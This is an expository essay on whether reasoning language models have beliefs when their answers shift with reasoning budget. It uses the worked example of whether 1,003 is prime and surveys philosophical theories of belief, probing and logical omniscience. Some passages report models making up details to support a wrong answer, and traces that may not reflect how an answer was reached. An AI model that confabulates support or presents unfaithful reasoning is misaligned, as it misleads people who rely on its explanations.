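# Attributing beliefs to language models whose answers depend on how long they reason

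## Why an answer that changes with reasoning makes belief hard to attribute

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues the text, and these ordinarily stay the same between conversations. A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers.

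People readily attribute beliefs to language models, saying, for example, that a model thinks the shop closes at six. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a debate across computer science, cognitive science, philosophy and economics over whether such attributions are legitimate. Reasoning models add a difficulty even if we grant that language models have beliefs. The same model can give one answer when it has to reply at once and the opposite answer after a few thousand words of reasoning, and it is unclear which answer, if either, an observer should report as the model's belief.

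### From question to trace to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software running the model then samples a token, meaning it picks one at random according to those probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

A reasoning model samples text in two stages, which Valluri, Nguyen and Grover describe in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026). It first samples a reasoning trace token by token until it produces a marker that ends the reasoning. It then samples the answer, with probabilities that depend on both the question and the trace. The software developer Armin Ronacher, in *What Is Reasoning* (2026), describes the trace as ordinary text that the model writes into a scratchpad, between markers that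 let other software separate it from the reply. OpenAI does not show users its models' raw traces, but it does report how many tokens the reasoning took.

In the notation of Valluri and colleagues, q is the question, a the answer and r the trace, and r≤b stands for the first b tokens of the trace. The probability of an answer after b tokens of reasoning is then

p(a | q, r≤b).

With b = 0, the model answers without reasoning first, whereas with b = 2,000 it answers with 2,000 tokens of its own reasoning in context. The answer probabilities may be quite different in the two cases, although the same weights produce them.

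The reasoning budget is how much reasoning a model may do before it answers. Developers set it as a maximum number of tokens or as an effort level. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", and its models may generate a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. Some current models do not let users switch reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, rejects requests to answer without reasoning, so an observer cannot get its unreasoned answer that way.

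Two details make the budget a less tidy quantity than it sounds. In the open-weight model GPT-OSS, as Ronacher shows, the effort level is simply a line in the instructions that precede the conversation ("Reasoning: low"). A model at low effort and the same model at high effort have therefore not read exactly the same text, even before either has begun to reason. And a model need not use what it may use. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens on several models and counted the tokens each one spent. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437, 575 and 620. GPT-5.1 averaged between 116 and 118 whatever the ceiling, because the service that passed on the requests turned all three ceilings into effort levels that came to the same thing. DeepSeek-R1 overran the lowest ceiling in 79% of calls. (How experimenters set budgets more reliably is a matter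 for the experiments themselves.)

### Why two runs of one question differ

The model samples each token, so the same question can produce different text each time, and an early difference in a trace changes the context for every later token. Users can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which should make every run the same.

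In practice, the output still varies between runs. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to how servers group requests into batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and the arithmetic rounds slightly differently for different sizes. A rounding difference in the fifth decimal place can change which token is chosen, but only when two tokens are almost equally probable. Long reasoning traces contain many such near-ties, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can cascade into different chains of thought and affect accuracy.

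Users often can't control temperature, because several commercial reasoning models refuse the setting or ignore it. Even at temperature 0, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models sitting an economics exam, reports that two runs of DeepSeek R1 on the same prompt produced traces whose token counts differed by about 13%. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and found that scores varied about as much at temperature 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more. So whatever the reasoning budget, a single run is weak evidence of what a model answers.

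### Belief, credence and elicitation

Philosophers use the word "belief" more broadly than people usually do in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) gives the standard sense as the attitude someone has whenever they take something to be the case or regard it as true. This need not involve any reflection. Most adults believe that they have heads, though they hardly ever think about it. Philosophers class belief as a propositional attitude, meaning an attitude towards a claim that could be true or false. Hope and doubt are other attitudes that people can have towards the same claim.

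Belief in a claim also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain is fairly sure it will.

An investigator can't observe a belief or credence directly and has to measure it through some form of elicitation, such as asking a question, offering a bet, or requesting a number between 0 and 1. The procedure may change what it measures. Smolin and Wilder point out that people are imperfect at turning fuzzy beliefs into precise statements, and that the way they are asked can influence the result. For the same reason, Smolin and Wilder treat any single model output as a noisy measurement. An investigator can also easily mistake another quantity for a credence. If a model answers "yes" in 90 runs out of 100, the 0.9 is the frequency of that answer, which doesn't establish that the model has a credence of 0.9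 in anything. Asking the same model for a probability might well produce 0.6.

A reasoning model's budget complicates the elicitation of beliefs. Extra reasoning could bring out a belief the model already had or create a new one, and the outputs look the same either way.

### An invented example: is 1,003 prime?

In a hypothetical case, someone asks a model whether 1,003 is prime and makes it answer immediately. It says yes. The person then asks the same question in a new conversation and lets the model reason. The model notes that the square root of 1,003 is a little under 32, so if the number is not prime, it has a prime factor no larger than 31. It tries the primes in order and finds that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 do not divide 1,003. It then finds that 17 × 59 = 1,003 and answers no.

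The correct answer is no, and we can see that without a theory of belief. But it is hard to say what the model believed when it answered yes, or what it believes between conversations.

New evidence normally explains a change of belief. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers hold that beliefs respond, more or less, to evidence, and that people typically form a belief because they have acquired evidence. In the example, the model has received no outside evidence about 1,003, and its weights and the question are unchanged. The only addition is text that the model generated, and the arithmetic in that text was already true before the model wrote it.

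A person who worked the sum on paper would be in much the same position, and most of us would readily say she had found out that 1,003 is not prime. But she would normally remember it the next day, whereas the model keeps its result only while the trace or the answer stays in its context, the text it is currently working from. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models carry earlier reasoning forward within a conversation by default. In a new conversation, a model asked for a quick answer is likely to say again that 1,003 is prime.

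### A change from the budget or a change from sampling

Before arguing about the model's beliefs, people should check whether the reasoning budget affected its answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that someone asks the model 100 times at each of two budgets whether 1,003 is prime. If it says yes 90 times at the short budget and 3 times at the long one, the extra reasoning changed its answers. If it says yes 60 times at both budgets, the extra reasoning had no effect. Yet in that second case, someone who asked only once at each budget would still see a quick yes followed by a considered no about a quarter of the time (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), and might mistake it for a change of mind.

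What matters for the budget, then, is the answer distribution averaged over all the traces the model might have sampled:

P_b(a | q) = Σ p(r≤b | q) · p(a | q, r≤b), summed over the possible traces r≤b.

A change caused by the budget is a difference between P_0 and P_b, while a change caused by sampling is a difference between two draws from the same P_b. Kraishan's GPT-5.1 runs show how easily the two could be confused. The model did the same amount of reasoning under all three ceilings, so a difference between its answers at "1,024" and "8,192" would probably come from sampling rather than the budget.

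Sampling can change the answer a model settles on, as well as add scatter around it. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason several times about the same case, such as how likely a given player in a game of Werewolf was to be the werewolf. They then asked repeatedly for a probability from each reasoning trace. Across 30 cases in each of three subject areas, the choice of trace typically accounted for about half of the variation in the stated probabilities. They therefore distinguish the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning the weights together with the particular text now in context. Two instances given the same question and the same reasoning budget can still go on to give systematically different answers. Anyone who assigns beliefs to instances will say that two such instances may disagree.

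There is good evidence that the reasoning budget itself also affects answers. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) estimated how many observations a model effectively uses when it predicts the next toss from earlier ones. When three models from the Qwen family answered directly, a record of 64 observations counted for between 17 and 30. After they reasoned, the same record counted for between 58 and 67, which is more than twice as much and close to the correct value. Two of the three models answered each prompt only once with reasoning on, so the study provides little evidence about run-to-run scatter, but a shift of that size in the same direction in all three is hard to attribute to chance.

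Reasoning does not change the answer to every question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of value orientations, compared five models with and without reasoning and found that each model's choices matched on 90% to 97% of items. Some of the remaining differences may come from sampling rather than reasoning. For most items, an observer could report the model's choice without mentioning the reasoning budget. The 1,003 example is one of the minority of cases where the observer would have to mention it.

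### Four possible verdicts

Suppose the change is real and the reasoning budget caused it. One interpretation is that the model believed 1,003 was prime, then reasoned and changed its mind. This fits the fact that the weights produce "yes" without further work, and it matches how we treat people who answer a question without pausing. But people under time pressure also guess. A contestant with one second left may shout "prime" without having any view about the number, and a model's forced reply could be a similar guess.

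Someone else may say that the model believed the considered answer all along, and that the quick reply was a slip or a poor measurement. Ordinary recall can work like this, as when a name we know takes a moment to come to mind. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's final answer in its internal activations while it was still writing out its reasoning. On fairly easy exam questions that mostly call for recall, they could often read the answer near the start. On difficult graduate-level science questions, the early readings were around chance and improved only as the reasoning went on. Trial division on 1,003 seems more like the difficult questions. Even the recall questions support this view less than they seem to, because a model forced to answer early usually gave its final answer there too, so its quick and considered answers mostly didn't conflict.

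The answer a model gives after longer reasoning is not always the better guide to what it believes, even if more reasoning tends to be better reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-20b, at low reasoning effort, declined to answer a factual question because it was uncertain. With longer reasoning, it grew steadily more confident in a wrong answer. The study also found signs that models in this state make up details to support the answer they started with. It would be strange to say that the model had believed the wrong answer all along, since the support for it first appeared in the reasoning trace.

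One can also stop looking for a single belief and instead attribute budget-relative beliefs, which the model holds only for a stated amount of reasoning. On this view, the model believes that 1,003 is prime at a budget of zero tokens and believes that it is not at a budget of 2,000. These beliefs don't contradict each other, just as two temperatures taken at different hours don't. But we don't ordinarily specify an amount of reasoning when we talk about belief. When we say that someone believes a bridge is safe, we expect to be able to predict what she will do whether or not she stops to think. The stated amount also has to be the reasoning the model actually did, since the requested limit may mean very little.

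The last possibility is that the model has no belief about whether 1,003 is prime. It tends to output "yes" when it answers immediately, and it can carry out a procedure that settles the question, but neither amounts to believing that 1,003 is prime or that it is composite. The model could still have other beliefs. If it names Paris as the capital of France in every run, however long it reasons, it might believe that and still have no belief about 1,003.

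Which verdict is right depends partly on what a belief is, and theories of belief differ on that. The choice matters in practice because saying that a model lied, was mistaken or changed its mind presupposes that it had a belief. If the model held all along that 1,003 is composite, its quick yes contradicted its belief and starts to look like a lie. If it held that the number is prime, the yes was an honest mistake. If it had no belief, the yes was a wrong output and neither description fits. Smolin and Wilder make this point about deception in general, which requires knowingly misleading someone, and note that one existing test for lying explicitly assumes that an evaluator can elicit a model's beliefs. An evaluator who elicits the belief after long reasoning and compares it with a statement the model made at once could record a lie when the only difference was how long the model had reasoned.

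## What theories of belief say about quick and considered answers

Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that someone believes something. Representationalists look for a state inside the believer. Dispositionalists look for a pattern in what the believer would say, do and feel. Interpretationists ask which beliefs and desires would make the best sense of the believer's behaviour. Most of these philosophers had people and other animals in mind, and they might dispute how this report applies their theories to a model's answers about the number 1,003.

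### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that believing the shop closes at six means having an internal state that represents this and plays the right causal role. For example, the state might combine with a wish for milk to make you leave the house by half past five. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), name Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske as advocates of this view.

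Neural networks can have internal states of roughly this kind. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a model's activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing text). Goldstein and Levinstein report that the probes classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that when researchers altered the activations to "flip" a square, the model's next move changed to suit the altered board, so the model was using the information the probes had found.

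In the 1,003 case, what the model believed depends on its internal state when it answered "yes". If its weights already held the factorisation 17 × 59 = 1,003, perhaps from training text, and the quick answer failed to draw on it, then the model believed the considered answer all along. If it instead computed a state that represented 1,003 as prime when it read the question, and the same state would have led it to put 1,003 in a list of primes, then it believed its quick answer and later changed its mind. If the "yes" came from a habit of calling unfamiliar odd numbers prime, with no state that represented anything about 1,003 in particular, then it had no belief on the matter until its trial division reached 17.

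A representationalist can't work out from the two answers alone which of these happened. Goldstein and Levinstein still think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers have much less behavioural evidence about models than about people but can inspect every number inside them.

Goldstein and Levinstein also suggest that a model's dispositional representations would be in its weights and its occurrent ones, those active at the moment, in its activations. On this view, because a reasoning trace doesn't change the weights, any new belief it produces is occurrent and is lost when the context ends. Between conversations, the only belief a model could have about 1,003 is one it acquired in training.

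### Dispositionalism

Gilbert Ryle thought of a belief as a tendency to do many different kinds of things. In his example, which Schwitzgebel quotes in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin readily says so, agrees when other people say so, and skates carefully.

Eric Schwitzgebel is the main contemporary defender of this approach. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he compares beliefs to character traits. A hot-tempered person matches a stereotype made up of dispositions, such as getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly, and a person who believes there is beer in the fridge matches a different stereotype. The dispositions include feelings and inferences as well as outward behaviour. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, he argues that this account fits our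 reasons for caring about beliefs. For example, we want to know what a friend thinks of a garment so that we can tell whether she would wear it or wince at it, and her brain's wiring matters to us only as far as it supports those reactions.

Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the comparison with character in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. Representationalists commonly object that people act as they do because of what they believe, so a belief must be something that underlies the dispositions and causes them. Schwitzgebel replies that "because" does not require such a hidden cause. A glass can break because it was fragile, and fragility is a disposition.

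Schwitzgebel thinks full belief involves conscious experience, and leaves open whether any AI system has that. For practical purposes he defines a substitute, belief*, that doesn't require consciousness. A language model has the belief* that P if it consistently says P when asked, often relies on P where P is relevant, rarely denies P or claims not to know, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. These dispositions must also be relatively stable, "unless new evidence against the truth of P is presented".

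Suppose, as before, that the model calls 1,003 prime in 90 of 100 runs at a short budget and in 3 of 100 at a long one. It meets the requirement for consistent answers at the short budget but not at the long one. The relevance requirement needs a separate test. If someone asks for the primes between 1,000 and 1,010, a model with the belief* that 1,003 is prime should list it along with 1,009, the only actual prime in that range. A model that called 1,003 prime but left it off the list would show very little of the pattern.

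The clause about new evidence is harder to apply, because it is unclear whether a model's own trace counts as evidence. If a user typed "17 × 59 = 1,003" into the conversation, we would certainly say that the model had received evidence, and the trace puts the same line in the same place. But the line in the trace did not come from outside, and the model was disposed to write it from the start. If the line counts as evidence, the model had a belief* that 1,003 is prime and gave it up for a good reason. If it does not, the model's dispositions were never stable enough for a belief* about whether 1,003 is prime. Schwitzgebel does not discuss reasoning budgets, and his definition is compatible with both readings.

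Schwitzgebel did come across a small natural case in March 2025, when he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, then listed manganese, iron and cobalt in order, and ended by answering cobalt. He concluded that models of that time probably had no belief* on such points, though he thought they might well have one about Paris being the capital of France.

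Dispositions also show themselves only under normal conditions. A woman who finds a friend's new dungarees hideous may keep quiet to spare his feelings, but she still finds them hideous. If reasoning is the normal condition for a reasoning model, an answer given without reasoning looks like an answer given under abnormal pressure, and the model's belief depends on its disposition to say, after reasoning, that 1,003 is composite. The model would then have believed the considered answer all along. But by the same argument, it would already believe the solution to every problem it could solve given time, which comes close to logical omniscience, the idealised condition of believing everything that follows from one's beliefs.

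### Audi's distinction

In *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994), Robert Audi distinguishes already having a belief from being disposed to form one. A person who has a dispositional belief holds it even while thinking of other things, and can retrieve it from memory when asked. Someone with only a disposition to believe hasn't yet formed the belief but would on considering the matter. For example, most adults would come to believe that 17 × 59 is 1,003 if they did the multiplication, but very few believe it already.

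Without assuming any memory store, a dispositionalist can accept the distinction between already believing something and being able to work it out. Someone who already believes that 1,003 is composite would be surprised to see it in a table of primes, while a person who would work it out only if asked would probably not notice the error.

By Audi's test, the model in the example did not believe all along that 1,003 is composite. Its trace doesn't look like recall, since it tries six primes that fail before it finds one that works, and a model that had stored the factorisation would have had little reason to start with 2. But the test also counts against treating the quick answer as a standing belief. Before anyone asked, the model probably had no stored view that 1,003 was prime either, only a disposition to form one view if it had to answer at once and another if it could reason. If so,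 it had no belief about 1,003 between conversations. That leaves open whether its quick "yes" expressed a belief that it formed on the spot.

This is hard to apply to language models because Audi was writing about people, and in a neural network the line between retrieving a belief and forming one is blurred. The weights contain no list of sentences, and a model has to compute even "Paris" through many layers. An investigator could instead test how easily the model reaches the answer without reasoning. If the model immediately answers that 17 × 59 is 1,003 and that 17 divides 1,003, it could easily have reached the considered answer, and the quick "yes" looks more like a slip. If it gets those questions wrong too, the reasoning probably produced the considered answer.

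The other difficulty is that a trace may not show how the model reached its answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether a trace is valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and that models sometimes perform better after training on nonsensical traces. So a page of trial division doesn't prove that the model found the factor that way. Audi's distinction rules out a prior belief that 1,003 is composite only if the reasoning actually produced the answer. It leaves open the cases in which a model is slow to recall something it has stored.

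### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, of whom Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the best known, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they are the best explanation of its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs as the views that would have to be true for those actions to promote those goals. An interpreter has to work out both together. A man who takes an umbrella probably believes that it will rain, but only if he wants to stay dry. Davidson adds a principle of charity, which requires the interpreter to start by assuming that the subject's beliefs are mostly true and fit together.

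If the model's goal is to answer correctly, the simplest interpretation of its quick answer is that it believed 1,003 was prime. This interpretation is still fairly charitable, because the arithmetic is awkward and the mistake is a small one. An interpreter who says the model believed all along that 1,003 was composite has to explain why it said the opposite, by attributing to it either a desire to mislead or a failure to express its belief. Nothing else in the case supports either explanation. An interpretationist will therefore usually prefer to say that the model believed each answer when it gave it.

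The quick answer might still be a guess. An interpreter could test this by letting the model reply "I'm not sure", or by penalizing a wrong answer more than no answer. If the model then stops saying "prime", the better interpretation is that it had no settled view and answered only because it had to. If it still says "prime", and also lists 1,003 among the primes when it has to answer quickly, then an interpreter who attributes the belief can predict more than the single reply that suggested it.

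Unstable behaviour is a serious problem for this theory. Murray Shanahan and others observe that small changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this observation and call instability potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to models. They suggest two replies. One is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, so the beliefs in a chess session need not match those in a poetry session. The other is that the model has a stable goal behind its varying outputs, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it does not believe.

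Neither reply was about reasoning budgets, and one applies to them better than the other. The appeal to separate agents fits the 1,003 example, because the two answers come from two conversations. But it implies that no single agent changed its mind, since one agent believed that the number was prime and another came to believe that it was not. Whether the believer is the model or the instance is a separate question. The appeal to insincerity fits the example badly, because a wrong answer about 1,003 seems unlikely to please anyone.

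Interpretationists can also accept budget-relative beliefs fairly easily, because they favor whichever attribution predicts best, and one that mentions the budget predicts these answers better than one that does not. But such an attribution can become empty. Unless "At zero tokens it believes that 1,003 is prime" predicts the model's other quick replies about 1,003, it adds nothing to the observation that the model said yes.

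### Cases in between, and reasoning in progress

All three theories allow for borderline cases, and Schwitzgebel thinks such cases are common. He argues in *In Between* (2001) that it may be inaccurate to describe a person either as believing something or as failing to believe it. One of his examples is a man who slowly forgets an acquaintance's name. For some years the man remembers it in some settings but not in others, and it would be odd to pick out a moment when the belief vanished.

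Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Gulf Between Occurrent Judgment and Dispositional Belief*, applies the idea to people who sincerely say that the races are intellectually equal but often act as though they were not. Their momentary judgment is clear, but their broader dispositions don't consistently match it, so they are in between believing it and not believing it. A model's "yes" or "no" about 1,003 could likewise be a clear judgment without a matching belief.

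Schwitzgebel argues that degrees of belief can't adequately describe in-between beliefs, and the model helps to show why a middling credence won't do. Someone with a credence of 0.5 that 1,003 is prime would hesitate however long she had to reply. The model in the example mostly answers yes at one budget and almost always answers no at the other, so 0.5 would describe it wrongly at both. "In between" suits the model when nobody has stated a budget, but its dispositions may be quite orderly once someone does.

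The philosopher Julia Staffel has described a different kind of unsettled state, which she calls a transitional attitude. A reasoner has transitional attitudes while her reasoning is unfinished and terminal attitudes when she concludes it. A detective who has interviewed two of five witnesses may lean towards thinking the gardener is guilty. She wouldn't arrest him yet, and if she later drops the idea, she hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

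The trial division on 1,003 passes through a state of this kind. There are 30 primes among the 201 whole numbers from 900 to 1,100, so before doing any division a reasoner might give a number in that range about a 15% chance of being prime. But only 39 of those numbers have no factor among 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, and 30 of the 39 are prime. A reasoner who had ruled out those six factors could sensibly put the chance for 1,003 at about 77%. The next division, by 17, reduces it to zero. An investigator who cut off the trace just before that step and demanded an answer would probably get "prime". That answer would be reasonable but a poor guide to the model's view, since the model had not finished forming one.

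Staffel's category fits the quick answer at zero budget less well, because the model has written no reasoning that it could leave unfinished and gives "yes" as its reply. Counting the computation inside a single step as unfinished reasoning would make every fast answer, including "Paris", transitional.

### The case for beliefs in language models

So far we have assumed that a language model can have beliefs. Millière and Buckner describe an especially strong argument for this by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever. Cappelen and Dever argue that we have good grounds for saying that chatbots literally answer our questions, and that only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question. Those grounds are therefore also grounds for attributing beliefs to the chatbot, and researchers do not need to look inside the model first.

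Cappelen and Dever's argument applies to any answer, quick or considered. A guess is also an answer, but someone who guesses need not believe what she says. She does have to believe other things, such as that someone has asked her about a number. So the argument may show that a model has some beliefs without showing that it believed 1,003 to be prime.

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald start from the idea that a language model resembles a library or a printing press, whose output has meaning because people wrote the text it draws on. But models also seem able to invent names that nobody has used before, for instance for the parts of a new picture they have just made out of typed characters. Lederman and Mahowald propose that models have beliefs and intentions if attributing them is the most tractable explanation of this behaviour. Lederman has also written with Simon Goldstein on how interpretationism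 applies to chatbots.

Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that models have internal representations, but they leave open whether models have stable enough dispositions to act. Coding agents are the best case for attributing beliefs to models. An agent that plans a change to a program, runs the tests and revises the plan when they fail seems to have beliefs about the code. But its goals come from the user's instructions, and it typically starts each session with no memory of the last.

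In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers introduces the term quasi-belief, which lets people discuss what models believe without settling these questions. A system has a quasi-belief that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of a system that believes P. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. He expects critics to say that models are too unstable even for quasi-beliefs, and he replies that a core of consistent behaviour gives an interpreter enough to start from, even if the model has no quasi-beliefs on some subjects.

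Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term "quasi-belief" is too generous. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements back into questions, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about them, yet Congdon thinks the difference between ELIZA and a modern model is more than one of degree. He also thinks that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model's beliefs are real. Chalmers could accept both points, because he never claimed that having quasi-beliefs was much of an achievement. For reasoning models, the term is limited in a different way, because using it avoids the question of whether the belief is real but still leaves open which answer the model quasi-believes.

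### Doubts, and the comparison with people

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human-like than they are. He argues that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because at a fundamental level all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things along the way. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. This reply seems right to me, though it shows only that models could have beliefs.

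Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's words could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, and that models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, the model's "yes" did not mean that 1,003 is prime, and an observer cannot take it as a statement of belief. Some philosophers reply that words can keep their meaning as they pass from speaker to speaker, whatever the latest speaker intends. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a speaker whose words lack meaning can still have beliefs. For example, a person who reads French aloud without understanding it may say nothing meaningful, but she still has many beliefs.

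Goldstein and Levinstein discuss another objection, suggested by Grace Helton's work. Helton argues that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong counter-evidence. A model's weights do not change after training, so it may seem unable to do this. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do adjust to new information within a conversation, and that people also forget much of what they learn. Reasoning traces strengthen this reply somewhat, since a model that finds the factor 17 drops its answer of "prime" without correction from a user.

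A change of answer after a little reasoning does not by itself rule out an earlier belief, though a sceptic may say it does. Human answers also change with thought. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say at once that the ball costs ten cents, and work out a moment later that it costs five. We don't usually conclude that they had no belief at first.

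Models differ from people in other ways too. Someone who has worked out the bat-and-ball problem usually keeps the corrected answer and can't return to her earlier state. A model doesn't carry the correction into a new conversation, and an observer can start it from the same state as often as he likes and get either answer, so neither answer permanently replaces the other. People also have some say in when they stop thinking. A person who says "ten cents" could have kept thinking, so her answer is some evidence that she was satisfied with it. A model given no reasoning budget had no such choice, so its answer doesn't show that it was satisfied.

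Measuring a model's credence instead of its belief does not avoid these doubts. Millière and Buckner report that Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue that the three usual methods are all unreliable. A model's stated credence depends partly on random sampling. Agreement between repeated runs depends on settings such as temperature. And the probability of a token is the probability of a piece of text, which need not match the model's confidence in what the text means.

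### Four standards for a belief inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's activations because its behaviour is limited evidence. A person betting for money has a reason to bet on what she thinks more likely, but a model can't collect winnings. They propose that an internal representation counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They do not consider reasoning budgets, so any conclusion about budgets is again an application of their proposal.

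Accuracy requires that what a probe decodes be mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. A model that wrongly represents 1,003 as prime with a budget of zero reasoning tokens does not violate this standard, because we should not expect it to know the factors of four-digit numbers without working them out. But the investigator has to fix the budget before choosing the test questions, since capital cities are a fair test at zero tokens and primality might become one at 2,000.

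Coherence requires that the representations be roughly consistent, survive rephrasing and extend to combinations of claims. Existing methods have done badly on this standard. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that had scored over 80% on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". The answers "1,003 is prime" and "1,003 is composite", given at different reasoning budgets, conflict, but coherence concerns a model's beliefs at one time, so they violate it only if someone attributes both beliefs to the model at once. A more telling test would ask, at zero budget, whether 1,003 is prime and whether it has a factor other than 1 and itself. If the probe decodes "true" for both claims, the model has no coherent quick belief on the question.

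Uniformity requires one decoding method to work across subjects, from cities to numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic standard, since an investigator could make little use of beliefs that needed a new method for every sentence. The same standard should apply across reasoning lengths, so a probe trained on activations at the start of a response should also work after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. If it doesn't, an investigator who sees the probe's reading change cannot tell whether the model's belief changed or only its encoding.

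The use standard requires the model to rely on the representation in producing its output. Researchers can test this by altering the representation and seeing whether the answer changes to match. The claim that the model believed the considered answer all along is hardest to defend under this standard. Suppose a probe found "1,003 is composite" in the activations just before the model said "prime". The model had the information but did not use it for that answer, so the representation fell short of a belief in the case under dispute. It might still qualify if the model relied on it elsewhere, for instance in leaving 1,003 off a list of primes.

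None of the four standards says how beliefs at different times should fit together. Herrmann and Levinstein leave that open, partly because philosophers agree less about it and partly because the measuring techniques are young. They do give the usual Bayesian rule, conditionalisation. If P₀ gives an agent's credences before she learns E, and E is all she learns, then her new credence in any claim A should be

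P₁(A) = P₀(A | E).

The rule works well for information from outside, such as a weather report. In the 1,003 case, E would be something like "17 × 59 = 1,003", a truth of arithmetic. On the standard idealisation, an agent gives such truths a credence of 1 from the start, and learning something already certain changes nothing, so P₁(A) = P₀(A). Such an agent would never have thought that 1,003 was prime. To describe the model's change as reasonable, we need an account of agents who can be unsure about arithmetic until they work it out.

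## What belief means for a reasoner with limited computation

Standard theories of belief and probability describe agents with unlimited time to think. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, set out the usual model, in which an agent knows a claim if it is true in every world she considers possible. Arithmetic is the same in all possible worlds, so she knows all of it without doing a single sum. She also knows whatever follows from what she knows. With Kφ standing for "the agent knows φ", this second property is

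(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ.

An agent with both properties is logically omniscient.

Probability theory leads to the same conclusion, because its laws require that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. By the same argument, she must be certain that 1,003 is composite before testing any divisors.

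A model that calls 1,003 prime when it answers without reasoning falls short of an ideal agent, which would already know that 1,003 is 17 × 59. If the model changes its answer after a page of trial division, the change looks irrational too, because an ideal agent would learn nothing new from the division. At best, the change corrects an error that an ideal agent would not have made.

The traditional argument for such a demanding standard is about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone will accept even though they guarantee her a loss. Suppose a reasoner has ruled out every prime factor of 1,003 up to 13 and has a credence of 0.77 that the number is prime. She will pay up to 77 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is. But 1,003 is 17 × 59, so the ticket is worthless, and a bookie who knows this can sell it to her at no risk. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery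 Eells with noticing that the bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks. Only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from every such bookie, so the argument implies that anyone who would bet on an open question in mathematics is irrational.

### Credences that change through thinking alone

Ian Hacking proposed a weaker standard in 1967, on which a claim is possible for a person if she does not know it to be false, and her credences have to be coherent only across what is possible for her in this sense. Someone who knows P, and knows that P implies Q, does not count as knowing Q until she draws the inference. By this standard, buying the bookie's ticket for 77 cents does not show that the reasoner was irrational, because she had not ruled out that 1,003 was prime.

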